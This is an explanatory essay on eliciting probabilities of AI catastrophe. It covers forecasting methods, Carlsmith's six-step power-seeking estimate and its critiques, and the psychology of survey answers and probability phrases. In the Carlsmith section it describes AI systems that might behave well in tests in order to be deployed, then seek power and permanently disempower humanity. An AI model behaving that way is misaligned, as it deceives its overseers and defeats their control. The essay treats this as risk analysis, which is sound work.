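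The groups were much closer when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The worried group gave a median probability of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable in the next thousand years. One sceptic said that a 1% risk of extinction was already high.

The institute's researchers also developed *conditional trees*, which are diagrams of such dependencies. Each point is a possible event, and each link shows how much that event would change the probability of the next. In a made-up medical example from *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a person has a 10% chance of being infected. Learning that they are vaccinated halves this to 5%, and then learning that they have been near a sick person multiplies it by 3.5, to 17.5%.

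The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that number. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions and asked eight superforecasters how much each answer would shift their view, giving less weight to large shifts that were unlikely. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The superforecasters' top-rated question concerned AI causing deaths on a large scale *and* people failing to respond effectively. Even the answer to that question would be expected to settle only about 6% of their uncertainty about extinction.

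The panel had only eight people, and they made some of these forecasts in under a minute each. The links in a tree also aren't necessarily causal. A crowd carrying umbrellas is evidence of rain, but handing out umbrellas won't cause it. Similarly, a worldwide halt to AI development might be most likely after a terrifying accident, so the risk in futures where a halt happens could be higher than the risk if governments agreed to one tomorrow. A government deciding whether to act needs to know what effect a halt would have, which a plain conditional probability may not measure.

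The method may still help someone work out their own answer. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) describes a person who first says 10%, then considers how a related event would affect the outcome and arrives at 13%. For example, they might give the event a 20% chance, and put the outcome at 45% if it happens and 5% if it doesn't, which gives (0.2 × 0.45) + (0.8 × 0.05) = 0.13. The person can now explain where the 13% came from, and someone else can say which part they reject, though neither 10% nor 13% is the true probability.

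### Carlsmith's six steps

Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, made the best-known attempt to calculate the probability of AI catastrophe from the probabilities of the steps leading to it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first drafted in 2021), he considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that make and carry out plans and understand how gaining power would help. He estimates the probability of each of six steps happening by 2070, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies the six probabilities.

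| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
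| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Several of these steps depend partly on what people do. Carlsmith spends a chapter on why anyone would deploy an AI system that would seek power. The developers may not know, because a capable system could behave well in tests in order to be released. They may suspect it and go ahead for profit, or to keep up with a rival, since they would receive most of the benefit while everyone shared the risk. As more organisations become able to build such systems, the chance grows that at least one of them will be careless. He compares the systems to a colony of genetically engineered chimpanzees, cleverer than humans, who can design vaccines and win elections for whoever employs them. Even people who knew that the chimpanzees might seize power would find it hard not to use them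 during a pandemic.

Carlsmith's estimate was about 5%. He raised it to more than 10% a year later, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares objects that this procedure tends to produce low numbers whatever the truth is. A person who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step something near 50%. Six such steps multiply to about 1.5%, and three to 12.5%. Soares put his own numbers into Carlsmith's three-step version (85%, 95% and 95%) and got 77%. With the six-step version he got 69%, though his view of the danger hadn't changed.

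Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier steps have already gone wrong. This is hard to do properly because steps often share a cause. Suppose there are three steps, and an even chance that humanity is careless. Each step has a 90% chance of going wrong if humanity is careless, and a 10% chance if it is careful. Taken alone, each step has a 50% chance of going wrong, and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 is 12.5%. But the chance that all three go wrong is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, which is 36.5%. Once one step has gone wrong, humanity is probably careless, so the probability for the next step should be 82% instead of 50%. Soares thinks people rarely raise the later numbers enough.

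The result also depends on whether people multiply the probabilities of the steps to catastrophe or those of the requirements for survival. Soares sketches an argument in which survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. If their probabilities are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of surviving is only 22.5%. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* similarly criticizes Carlsmith's steps for treating safety as the avoidance of a catastrophe when it may be a goal that people have to reach.

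Carlsmith replied that some claims do require several separate things to happen, and that multiplying their probabilities is right in those cases. His example was a prediction that you'll win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He thinks his own argument has about three real parts, since AI has to arrive, making it safe has to be hard, and people have to fail. He also doubted that survival requires everything on Soares's list, because people might manage with less than 20 years. Both have a point, but Soares's complaint can't explain most of their disagreement. Soares's own answer fell by only eight points when he doubled the number of steps, while his answer and Carlsmith's were more than 60 points apart.

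Long calculations can produce even lower results. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates combined a series of conditional probabilities and got an average of about 1.6%, but warned readers not to rely on it because the uncertainty in the parts spans several orders of magnitude. A breakdown like Carlsmith's is most useful for showing which step two people disagree about, and the final product is much less reliable.

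### Asking for a policy instead

Yudkowsky, whom many people wrongly credit with inventing p(doom), has asked people to stop using it. One of his reasons is that a useful figure would depend on what people do. He would rather ask people what "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" they think would prevent extinction. They would then name the mildest action that makes P(extinction|action) acceptably low, instead of estimating that probability for a given action. Somebody who sees no danger can answer "nothing".

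Answers to it can be informative. One reader of *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* said that if AGI needs far more computing power than today's best models, the minimum would be a permanent worldwide halt enforced jointly by China and the United States. If AGI needs little computing power, the reader thought that possibly no policy would be enough. A percentage would not have revealed the reader's views on the technology and the danger, or the proposal.

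Other readers found the question hard to interpret. It doesn't say whether the policy would be a treaty, a national law or a decision by one company. It seems to ask for a single measure when several weak ones might work together, though a package of measures can count as one policy. A more serious problem is the word "prevent". No policy brings the risk to zero, so a person has to guess whether the asker would accept a remaining risk of 10%, 1% or less, and the answer again depends on a percentage, which Yudkowsky wanted to avoid. One reader thought this was pedantic, since people who ask how to fix a door don't expect a probability that a new hinge will work. Another replied that fixing a door is much easier than planning for the future. Nobody in 1920 could have named the minimum policy that would keep Germany from invading France for 50 years, but people could have discussed sensibly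 which policies would make peace more likely.

The question also leaves out whether anyone will adopt the policy. Maya and Tom could both answer that a ban on building superintelligence with present methods would be enough. An interviewer would conclude that they agree, without learning that Maya expects people to hold back anyway while Tom thinks the ban has no chance.

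## How a belief becomes a percentage

Even when an interviewer specifies the outcome, the deadline and the condition, the person still has to come up with a number, and many people don't have one in mind. They hold an outright belief, such as "that won't happen" or "it might", and make up a percentage when asked for one. Psychologists and economists studied how people do this long before anyone asked about p(doom), often with questions about illness and death. They found that the number depends partly on what the person believes and partly on how the question is asked.

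Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a good example in *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. While Lina Khan headed the US Federal Trade Commission, she told a New York Times podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI, so she leaned towards a low risk of extinction. When the interviewer asked whether she saw no chance of it at all, she answered, in Karger's paraphrase, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." She offered this figure as a reassuring answer, although Hubinger's ">10%" made headlines as a warning.

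### "Fifty-fifty"

When researchers ask people how likely they are to die of breast cancer or from smoking, suspiciously many answer 50%, compared with how many give nearby numbers. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, ran two studies to find out why, comparing an open question, for which people had to supply their own number, with a scale that displayed the possible answers. The excess of 50s appeared only with the open question.

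People's beliefs about cancer presumably don't depend on the layout of a form, so the extra 50s can't all reflect what people believed. Fischhoff and De Bruin concluded that some people were thinking of the phrase "fifty-fifty", which can mean "I have no idea", and wrote 50. *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2000) also describes people who say "50" without meaning 50%.

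You can't consistently answer 50% whenever you know nothing, even though a thing either happens or it doesn't. Someone who knows equally little about AI, pandemics and nuclear war would have to give each a 50% chance of being what finally kills everyone. Those chances add up to 150%, but the total can't exceed 100% because at most one of the three can be the final cause.

A few people who answer 50% because they have no idea can change a survey's result. Suppose 100 people estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Eighty answer 2%, and the other 20 have no idea and answer 50%. The average is 11.6%, but it would be 2% without those 20 answers.

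Mean: (80 × 2% + 20 × 50%) / 100 = 11.6%

Median: 2%

The 20 people who have no idea contribute 10 of the 11.6 percentage points in the mean. A journalist who reports the mean will write that the public thinks there is a 12% chance of extinction, although nobody in the survey gave an answer close to that.

Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, warns that taking the 50s at face value biases any average. But discarding them all is also a mistake, because some people who say 50% mean it. If five of the 20 do, the average should include those five and the 80 who said 2%, which gives a mean of 4.8%. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, look for ways to redistribute the excess 50s across the other answers. This may correct an average, but it doesn't show what any one person meant.

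People who answer 50% because they have no idea have little effect on the median until they make up about half the group. If 51 of the 100 had answered 50%, the median would have been 50% too. A median doesn't help a journalist interviewing one person. The journalist can only ask whether that person's "fifty-fifty" means "as likely as not" or "I can't say".

People's percentages can contain real information, at least about a subject on which they have some experience. *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) compared open questions with scales drawn on the page. With every format, people's answers were related to their actual health and health habits, and the drawn scales did slightly better. People liked a straight-line scale best, whether or not they were good with numbers.

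### Round numbers

The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, asks people for the per cent chance of various future events. Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari found strong evidence in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010) that people round their answers. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018), also using this survey, describes large clusters of answers at multiples of 10 and 5.

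A rounded answer represents a range. Someone who answers only in multiples of 10 may say 10% for any belief from about 5% to 15%, and 0% for any belief below about 5%, whether it is one chance in 30 or one in 30 million. Rounding hardly matters in the middle of the scale, because few decisions depend on whether a risk is 48% or 50%, but near zero it can hide the difference between a serious danger and a negligible one.

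In the published version of their study, which covers 2002 to 2014, Giustinelli and colleagues report that about half of the respondents rounded less near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale, while only about 5% did the opposite. People's rounding habits also stayed fairly stable between survey rounds, so a person's other answers help in interpreting any one of them. If someone has answered 3% and 12% to other questions, their 10% is probably meant quite exactly, whereas a 0% from someone who only ever answers 0, 50 or 100 is much less informative.

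In 2016, researchers added a more direct check to the same survey by asking people whether the probability they had just given was exact or rounded. They invited those who had rounded to give an exact number or a range. This is useful because some people round to save effort and others to show that they aren't sure. Some economists use the share of round answers in a survey to measure how uncertain people are.

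Because people round their answers, the median can also jump when only a few answers change. If 50 people answer 5% and 51 answer 10%, the median is 10%, and one person switching from 10% to 5% would halve it. A reader who sees the median estimate of extinction go from 5% in one survey to 10% in the next might think opinion has shifted a great deal, even if hardly anyone has changed their mind.

### One chance in thirty million

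In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the risk of various disasters. It also put the extinction questions to 912 college graduates from the general public. Their median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both numbers fell between the specialists' answers and the superforecasters'. Karger's first thought was that the institute could have "just asked random people on the internet".

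The institute then gave the same group a different form, which listed ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in your lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The institute asked people to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction.

| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", beside the examples | Size of the drop |
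|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

Karger has described the change as many orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). The institute's own report of the tournament supports this, with both drops at nearly six orders of magnitude. With about eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of everyone dying is an average loss of 160 million lives, while a 1 in 30 million chance is an average loss of about 270. The same people supplied both numbers, but a government comparing costs and benefits would act very differently on each.

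The comparison doesn't show what caused the drop, because the institute changed two things at once. It asked for answers as "1 in X" instead of a percentage, and it gave people a list of very rare events. People were also answering for the second time, and some may have reconsidered.

The format probably had some effect, though not nearly enough to explain a factor of 600,000. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20 people". So a person who wants to convey a tiny risk may give a smaller probability as "1 in X" than as a percentage. People also mostly see percentages used for things like elections, where either result is possible, and "one in a million" used for lotteries. The same guide recommends frequencies for risks below 1%, where percentages need awkward decimals. But it tells communicators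 not to compare "1 in X" figures with different values of X, which the institute's list required people to do ten times.

The examples look like the bigger influence. Karger's team later repeated the exercise without the rarest events on the list, and several people chose the lowest number left. Karger thinks these people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may just be trying to tell the researchers that they think the risk is very low. If the second explanation is right, someone who answers "1 in 30 million" is using whatever small number was available to express an outright belief that the risk is very low.

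One reader of the results suggested an experiment to separate the effect of the answer format from that of the examples. One group would see the rare events as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%. Another would answer in the "1 in X" format after seeing only fairly common events, such as rolling a five or dying in a car accident. If the first group gave tiny answers and the second didn't, the examples would be responsible.

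There is little reason to treat either of the public's numbers as the true one. People who think in whole percentages have no option between 0% and 1%, so "almost certainly not" easily becomes 1% or 2%. A list of odds that includes lightning and a newborn becoming president pushes answers lower, even though the number of babies who become president has no bearing on AI.

Estimates of small probabilities can vary widely between surveys even when the wording stays the same. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes two surveys by a researcher named Greenberg, each with more than 200 people from the same online platform. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 1% in one survey and 0.00001% in the other, which is 100,000 times smaller. A likely reason is that some people answer "practically zero" and others a few per cent. If the two groups are about equal in size, a handful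 of answers can determine which group the median falls in.

Greenberg offered 18 possible answers, six of them below 1%. In a 2015 survey by Randle and Eckersley, the lowest answer was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance". Anyone who chose it counted as seeing a 1% risk, so the survey couldn't produce a lower estimate.

Asking people for a probability may raise the number they give. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, explains that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but that they overestimate its probability once someone asks them to think about it. An interviewer who wants to know how much people worry about extinction day to day can therefore get a misleadingly high number just by bringing it up.

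It isn't clear how far this applies to specialists. As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the second form on its experts or superforecasters. One of its employees expected a smaller effect, because most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That seems right, but a smaller effect could still be large. If the second form lowered the experts' answers by a factor of a thousand, far less than it lowered the public's, a 3% risk would become 0.003%.

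Comparison with known risks can also make people more accurate. During the podcast, Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, to guess the chance that someone in the United States will die from a bee or wasp sting. She said it was lower than 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning is 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning nowadays and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. According to Karger, the right answer is about 1 in 50,000, so the comparison took her from at least 20 times too low to nearly correct. He didn't know whether it would help most people. It also helped that stings are a similar kind of risk to lightning, unlike AI.

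### Splitting the event into causes

Suppose you ask one group of people how likely it is that someone died of natural causes, and another group how likely it is that the person died of "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes". The second group will give a higher probability, even though the two descriptions cover the same deaths. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that a description seems more probable when it brings more supporting evidence to mind. If s(A) is the support a person finds for A, and s(B) the support for the alternative, then the judged probability of A is

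P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A list of causes reminds people of evidence that the general description didn't, so the support s(A) rises. Suppose a person finds 1 unit of support for "AI causes human extinction" and 19 for "it doesn't", which gives a probability of 1/20, or 5%. If an interviewer changes the first description to "AI causes extinction by taking control, by designing a virus, by starting a war or in some other way", and this doubles its support to 2 units, the probability becomes 2/21, or 9.5%. If the interviewer instead lists only the ways of surviving (the technology stalls, governments restrict it, researchers make it safe, or it turns out to be harmless), and this doubles the 19 units to 38, the probability falls to 1/39, or 2.6%.

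The effect doesn't depend on people taking a hint, such as assuming that heart disease is important because a researcher mentioned it. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Everyone knew that chance had picked the number, so it couldn't be a hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

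Tversky and Koehler found that when people judge several possibilities separately, their answers tend to add up to more than 100%, and that the excess is larger for probabilities than for estimates of how often something happens. A question about human extinction has to ask for a probability, since there is no population of human species in which to count how many die out. They also found that when there are only two possibilities, people's answers do add up to 100%. A person who gives extinction 5% and survival 95% is consistent in this basic sense, but might have said 10% and 90%, which is just as consistent, if the interviewer had described extinction in more detail.

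The higher number can be the better one, because someone who had never thought of an AI-designed virus learns of it from the list and ought to raise their estimate a little. But people also raise it for causes they already knew about. Soares complained that multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps, as Carlsmith did, tends to push the result down. Adding up the probabilities of separate causes that would each be enough tends to push it up, so a researcher can lower or raise an estimate by choosing how to divide the event.

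### "How likely by 2100?" or "By what year?"

For an event that could happen at any time, an ideal forecaster would have in mind a curve showing the probability that the event has happened by each year. An interviewer can ask about this curve in two ways. A *fixed-year* question names a year and asks for the probability, such as "How likely is it by 2100?" A *fixed-probability* question names a probability and asks for the year, such as "By what year will it be 50% likely?" Both kinds of answer are points on the same curve, so the choice of question shouldn't matter.

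For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when AI would reach various abilities. Some questions fixed the time at 10, 25 or 50 years ahead and asked for a probability, while others fixed the probability at 10%, 50% or 90% and asked for a time. The choice affected the forecasts on every prediction question, and in the trial runs as well. The team had no way to tell which version was better, so it averaged the two.

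A more recent survey shows where the trouble may come from. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would first have subjective experience, meaning it could perceive and feel things from its own point of view. Each person received one of the two kinds of question.

| | AI researchers | Public |
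|---|---|---|
| **Fixed year: median probability** | | |
| By 2024 (when the survey took place) | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| **Fixed probability: median year** | | |
| 10% likely | 2030 | 2030 |
| 50% likely | 2050 | 2050 |
| 90% likely | 2100 | 2075 |

The two versions produced different answers for the year 2100. Among researchers who had to give a probability, the median was 70% by 2100. Among those who had to give a year, half thought the event would be 90% likely by 2100 or sooner. The public's answers differed even more, with a median of 60% by 2100 in one version and 90% by 2075 in the other.

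Part of the reason may be that people who had to give a year couldn't answer "never". In a separate question, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that no AI system will ever have subjective experience. Anyone who believes that can't give more than a 75% chance for any date, so they can't name a year by which the event is 90% likely. At least half of the public were in this position but still had to give a year. Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made the forecasts earlier and less reliable.

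They also fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and compared the years in which the curves reached 50%. Those years did not differ significantly between the two kinds of question. The raw answers differ at the far end, where the missing "never" matters most, and the middle of the curves seems sound. This suggests that careful analysis can remove some of the effect, though it doesn't overturn the 2017 result, which concerned different events.

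The lack of a "never" option would cause problems at much lower probabilities in a question about extinction. Someone who thinks there is a 3% chance that AI will ever cause human extinction can't truthfully answer even "By what year will it be 10% likely?" If they name a distant year to be polite, the researcher will record a p(doom) of at least 10%, more than three times their actual estimate. A question that gives a year and asks for the probability lets the same person answer 3% or 0%.

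### What practice can improve

There is good evidence that people can learn to turn beliefs into probabilities more accurately. In a three-year forecasting tournament on world politics, thousands of people estimated the probabilities of hundreds of events. They were well calibrated, with an average overconfidence of about 3%. Some took a course on probability that lasted less than an hour, and they remained more accurate than the others for the rest of the year. Both groups improved with practice, and the trained group seemed to improve faster. Forecasters who worked in teams did best.

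These results answer the objection that percentages are meaningless for events that happen only once. Every election and every war is unique in some way, but researchers can check a forecaster's calibration across many of them. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that sceptics of such percentages have included John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes.

Rewards also improve forecasts. Karger and his colleagues divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups and had them forecast events that would soon be settled. The first group received no reward for accuracy, the second earned money for being close to the truth, and the third earned money for correctly predicting what superforecasters would say. The two rewarded groups did about equally well, and both beat the first. Researchers can use the third group's method for questions about extinction, because they can pay people for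 predicting an expert panel's answer without waiting until 2100. But if the panel is wrong about AI, this method rewards people for making the same mistake.

It is much harder to show that practice improves estimates of extinction, because forecasters have no results to learn from. They also learn slowly from other rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated events, and none of them happens. If 1% was right, the chance of that result was 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the right figure was 0.1%, the chance was 90% (0.999¹⁰⁰). So even after 100 forecasts, the forecaster can't be sure whether the estimates were right or ten times too high.

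To get round this, Karger asks people about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges, to find out which ways of asking produce the most accurate answers. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways work better than others. He would then move to harder questions, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now, for which today's figures are only a rough guide. He accepts that moving from there to questions about AI is a further jump.

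He still thinks people should ask for the numbers. Politicians who argue about AI laws already assume that the risk is or isn't big enough to matter, and he would rather they said how big they think it is, so that others can disagree. He compares this with the surveys that have asked economists about future inflation since the 1960s, though those economists find out every year how far off their forecasts were.

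## "Probably not", "10%" and other ways to answer

An interviewer who doubts that people can produce meaningful percentages can ask "Do you expect AI to kill everyone?" instead. The answer expresses an outright belief, while the answer to "How likely is it?" expresses a credence. People usually move between the two easily. For example, someone who gives rain a 90% chance will also say they expect rain. But philosophers have found it hard to explain how belief and credence are connected.

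### Belief and credence

One simple proposal is that believing something just means having a high enough credence in it. The matching rule for rational belief is that it is rational to believe something exactly when it is rational to have a credence in it above a certain threshold. The philosopher Richard Foley named this rule the *Lockean thesis*, after some remarks by John Locke. Silva (2024), in *The Lockean Thesis*, notes that philosophers agree on little about the threshold except that it lies between 0.5 and 1, and some think it varies with the situation. A rival proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* is that you should believe whatever you think is more likely true than false, which sets the threshold at 0.5, the lowest sensible value.

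The threshold for belief affects what people can say about AI. Someone who gives extinction a 30% chance gives survival 70%. If the threshold is 60%, this person believes that humanity will survive. If it is 80%, they have no belief either way. They can truthfully say "I don't expect extinction" in both cases, but they expect survival only in the first.

Listeners easily miss this difference, because in English "I don't think it will happen" normally means "I think it won't happen". The philosophers Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre treat this habit as one sign that "think" and "believe" are weak words, which people need very little evidence to use. *Strong belief is ordinary* replies that several other English expressions for belief don't behave this way. An interviewer who asks what people "think" will happen may therefore get a yes from someone who puts the chance only slightly above 50%.

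The best-known objection to the Lockean thesis involves a lottery. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. Your credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so if the threshold for belief is lower than that, you may believe it will lose. The same goes for every other ticket. If you can combine your beliefs, you end up believing that all 1,000 tickets will lose, although you know that one will win.

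Many defenders of the thesis respond that you can't always combine beliefs. Silva gives the example of 12 independent claims, each with a 0.9 probability of being true. The chance that all 12 are true is only about 0.28. Authors seem to accept something like this when they stand by every sentence of a book but admit in the preface that it must contain a mistake.

The same arithmetic applies to extinction. Suppose someone thinks humanity faces 12 unrelated dangers and has a 90% chance of surviving each. This person can truthfully say of any one danger that it probably won't kill everyone, but they should also think there is a 72% chance that at least one of the 12 will. This is hard to notice without numbers, because "probably not" doesn't give a specific probability to multiply.

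Before a lottery draw, many people hesitate to say flatly that their ticket will lose, even when the probability of losing is 0.999. After reading the results in a newspaper, they say it readily, though newspapers sometimes print the wrong number. Some philosophers conclude that statistics alone never justify an outright belief. A person who gives extinction by AI a 1% probability may be similarly reluctant to say "it won't happen", and prefer "almost certainly not".

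One solution is to count only complete certainty as belief, but then hardly anyone who has thought about the subject believes that humanity will survive the century. Other philosophers hold that belief and credence are separate states of mind, neither of which is a version of the other. That view fits how many people answer surveys, since they seem to have an opinion about extinction before they have a percentage.

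### Five people and three questions

Suppose five people have different credences that AI will kill everyone by some agreed date. The table shows how they might answer three questions honestly.

| Credence | "Do you expect it?" | "Is there a real chance?" | "What is your probability?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | "No" | "Hardly" | "1%" |
| 10% | "No" | "Yes" | "10%" |
| 30% | "Probably not" | "Yes" | "30%" |
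| 55% | "I suppose so" | "Yes" | "55%" |
| 95% | "Yes" | "Yes, much more than a chance" | "95%" |

Two of these answers could easily have been different. The person at 55% expects extinction only if "expect" means "think more likely than not". If the threshold were 80%, they would have to say "I don't know". The person at 1% might well say there is a real chance, since most people would think 1% very high for a disaster of this size.

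A reporter who interviewed all five could accurately write that most of them don't expect AI to kill everyone, that four out of five see a real chance of it, or that their average estimate is 38%, and the resulting articles would be very different.

The percentages carry the most information. Someone who knows that a person's credence is 10% can work out roughly how that person would answer the other two questions. Those answers wouldn't reveal the percentage, because "no" could come from someone at 1% or at 10%, and "yes, there's a real chance" could come from anyone between 10% and 95%. That is a good reason to ask for a number, as long as the person really has one and the listener works out what it implies for the other questions.

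### How much people disagree about a phrase

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, had meant a chance of about 65% and was alarmed to learn that a State Department official had understood a much lower one. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

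In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent proposed a fixed number for each phrase. "Probably not" would mean about 30%, give or take 10 percentage points, and "almost certainly not" would mean about 7%, give or take 5. On this scale, someone who thinks extinction has a 10% chance should say "almost certainly not", and "probably not" would exaggerate the danger.

Later organisations drew up their own scales, which don't agree with each other. A 10% chance is "unlikely" on the NATO scale reproduced in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022), but "very unlikely" on the scale American intelligence agencies now use. Few people outside these organisations have seen either scale.

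The psychologists Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu developed a method for finding out what ordinary readers understand by a probability phrase. Participants judge how well the phrase describes each of a series of probabilities, so they don't have to match it to a single number. "Unlikely" might fit 20% perfectly, 35% partly and 60% not at all. For *Predicting the directionality of probability words from their membership functions* (2003), Budescu, Wallsten and a colleague used 11 probabilities from 0 to 1. A phrase normally covers a wide range of probabilities, and the range differs between people. In one study that Teigen cites, people translated "not certain" as anything from 5% to 70%.

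Climate scientists ran into this problem with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which define "likely" as above 66% and "unlikely" as below 33%. Budescu and his colleagues showed people sentences from these reports and asked what probabilities the writers had in mind. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the results. Without a key to the phrases, people's best guesses fell within the official range 21% of the time. A link to the key didn't help (19%), and printing the range inside the sentence raised the figure only to 30%. On average, people put "unlikely" at 44% and "likely" at 54%, a small difference for two phrases that the IPCC uses as opposites. Their interpretations also varied with their politics and their existing beliefs about climate change, and people are probably no more neutral when they interpret phrases about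 AI.

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 924 people, about half of them Australian, using sentences from American intelligence reports. For each sentence, participants gave a lowest, a best and a highest estimate of the probability the writers meant. The researchers then measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official range. If the official range is 5–20% and a person's range is 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

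| How people could see the official range | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% |
| By clicking a link | 39% |
| By holding the mouse over the phrase | 40% |
| In brackets after the phrase | 66% |

Only about half of those who had to click or use the mouse ever did so. People also disagreed more about what "unlikely" and "very unlikely" meant than about "likely" and "very likely". They may disagree about "probably not" too, although the researchers didn't test that phrase. Participants put "unlikely" at 22% to 29% on average, depending on whether they saw it in a sentence. If people understand "probably not" in much the same way, they will overestimate the probability when someone uses it to mean 10%.

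But in a different task, people take "unlikely" to mean "never". When researchers asked for an example of an "improbable" exam grade, people tended to name one that no student had received, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. So the same word can suggest a 25% chance to someone thinking in percentages and no chance to someone imagining what will happen.

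"Low risk" may be even more misleading. Teigen describes a scale that one health authority recommended, on which a medical risk is "high" above 1% and "low" only below 0.01%. Students, and even doctors, take "low risk" to mean about 5% to 10%. Somebody who calls a 10% chance of human extinction a low risk is using the words as many people do, but 10% is ten times that scale's threshold for a high risk.

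People also soften their words on purpose. Doctors may say that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Patients often realise this, but not always. Coxon accused AI executives of something similar when he complained about the sensible-sounding words they choose for the press. People can also adjust a number on purpose, but others can then compare it with the other numbers that person has given and ask why they are inconsistent.

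### Which way an answer points

Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone can truthfully answer either "10%" or "probably not". The second answer is less exact, since someone who thinks the chance is 1% or 30% could give it too. The two answers may also leave listeners thinking about different things, because "10%" is the chance that extinction happens, while "probably not" is mostly about it not happening.

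Psychologists call this property *directionality* and measure it by asking people to finish a sentence. If the sentence begins "It is possible that she will win the match, because", people write that she is a strong player. If it begins "It is uncertain whether she will win the match, because", they write about her opponent. Even phrases for low probabilities, such as "a slight possibility", can lead people to give reasons why the event would happen.

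A phrase's direction can change what people decide. In *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Teigen and Brun, 1999), participants advised a patient who was considering a new and controversial migraine treatment. Nearly everyone recommended it when told there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only a third did when told this was "quite uncertain". People take both phrases to mean a probability of about 30% to 35%. A third group, which got only a number, was more evenly split than the other two, with 58% recommending the treatment.

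This supports the claim that two answers can have very different effects even when the same credence is behind them. It's weaker evidence about "10%", because numbers direct people's attention towards or away from an event less strongly than words do. When people finished a sentence about a team's 30% chance of success, they gave reasons for success about half the time. But with unwelcome events, they mostly gave reasons why the event would happen, even at probabilities below 30%. A person who hears "a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" will therefore probably think about how it might happen. However, Teigen gives no result for exactly 10%, and migraine and sport are very different topics from extinction.

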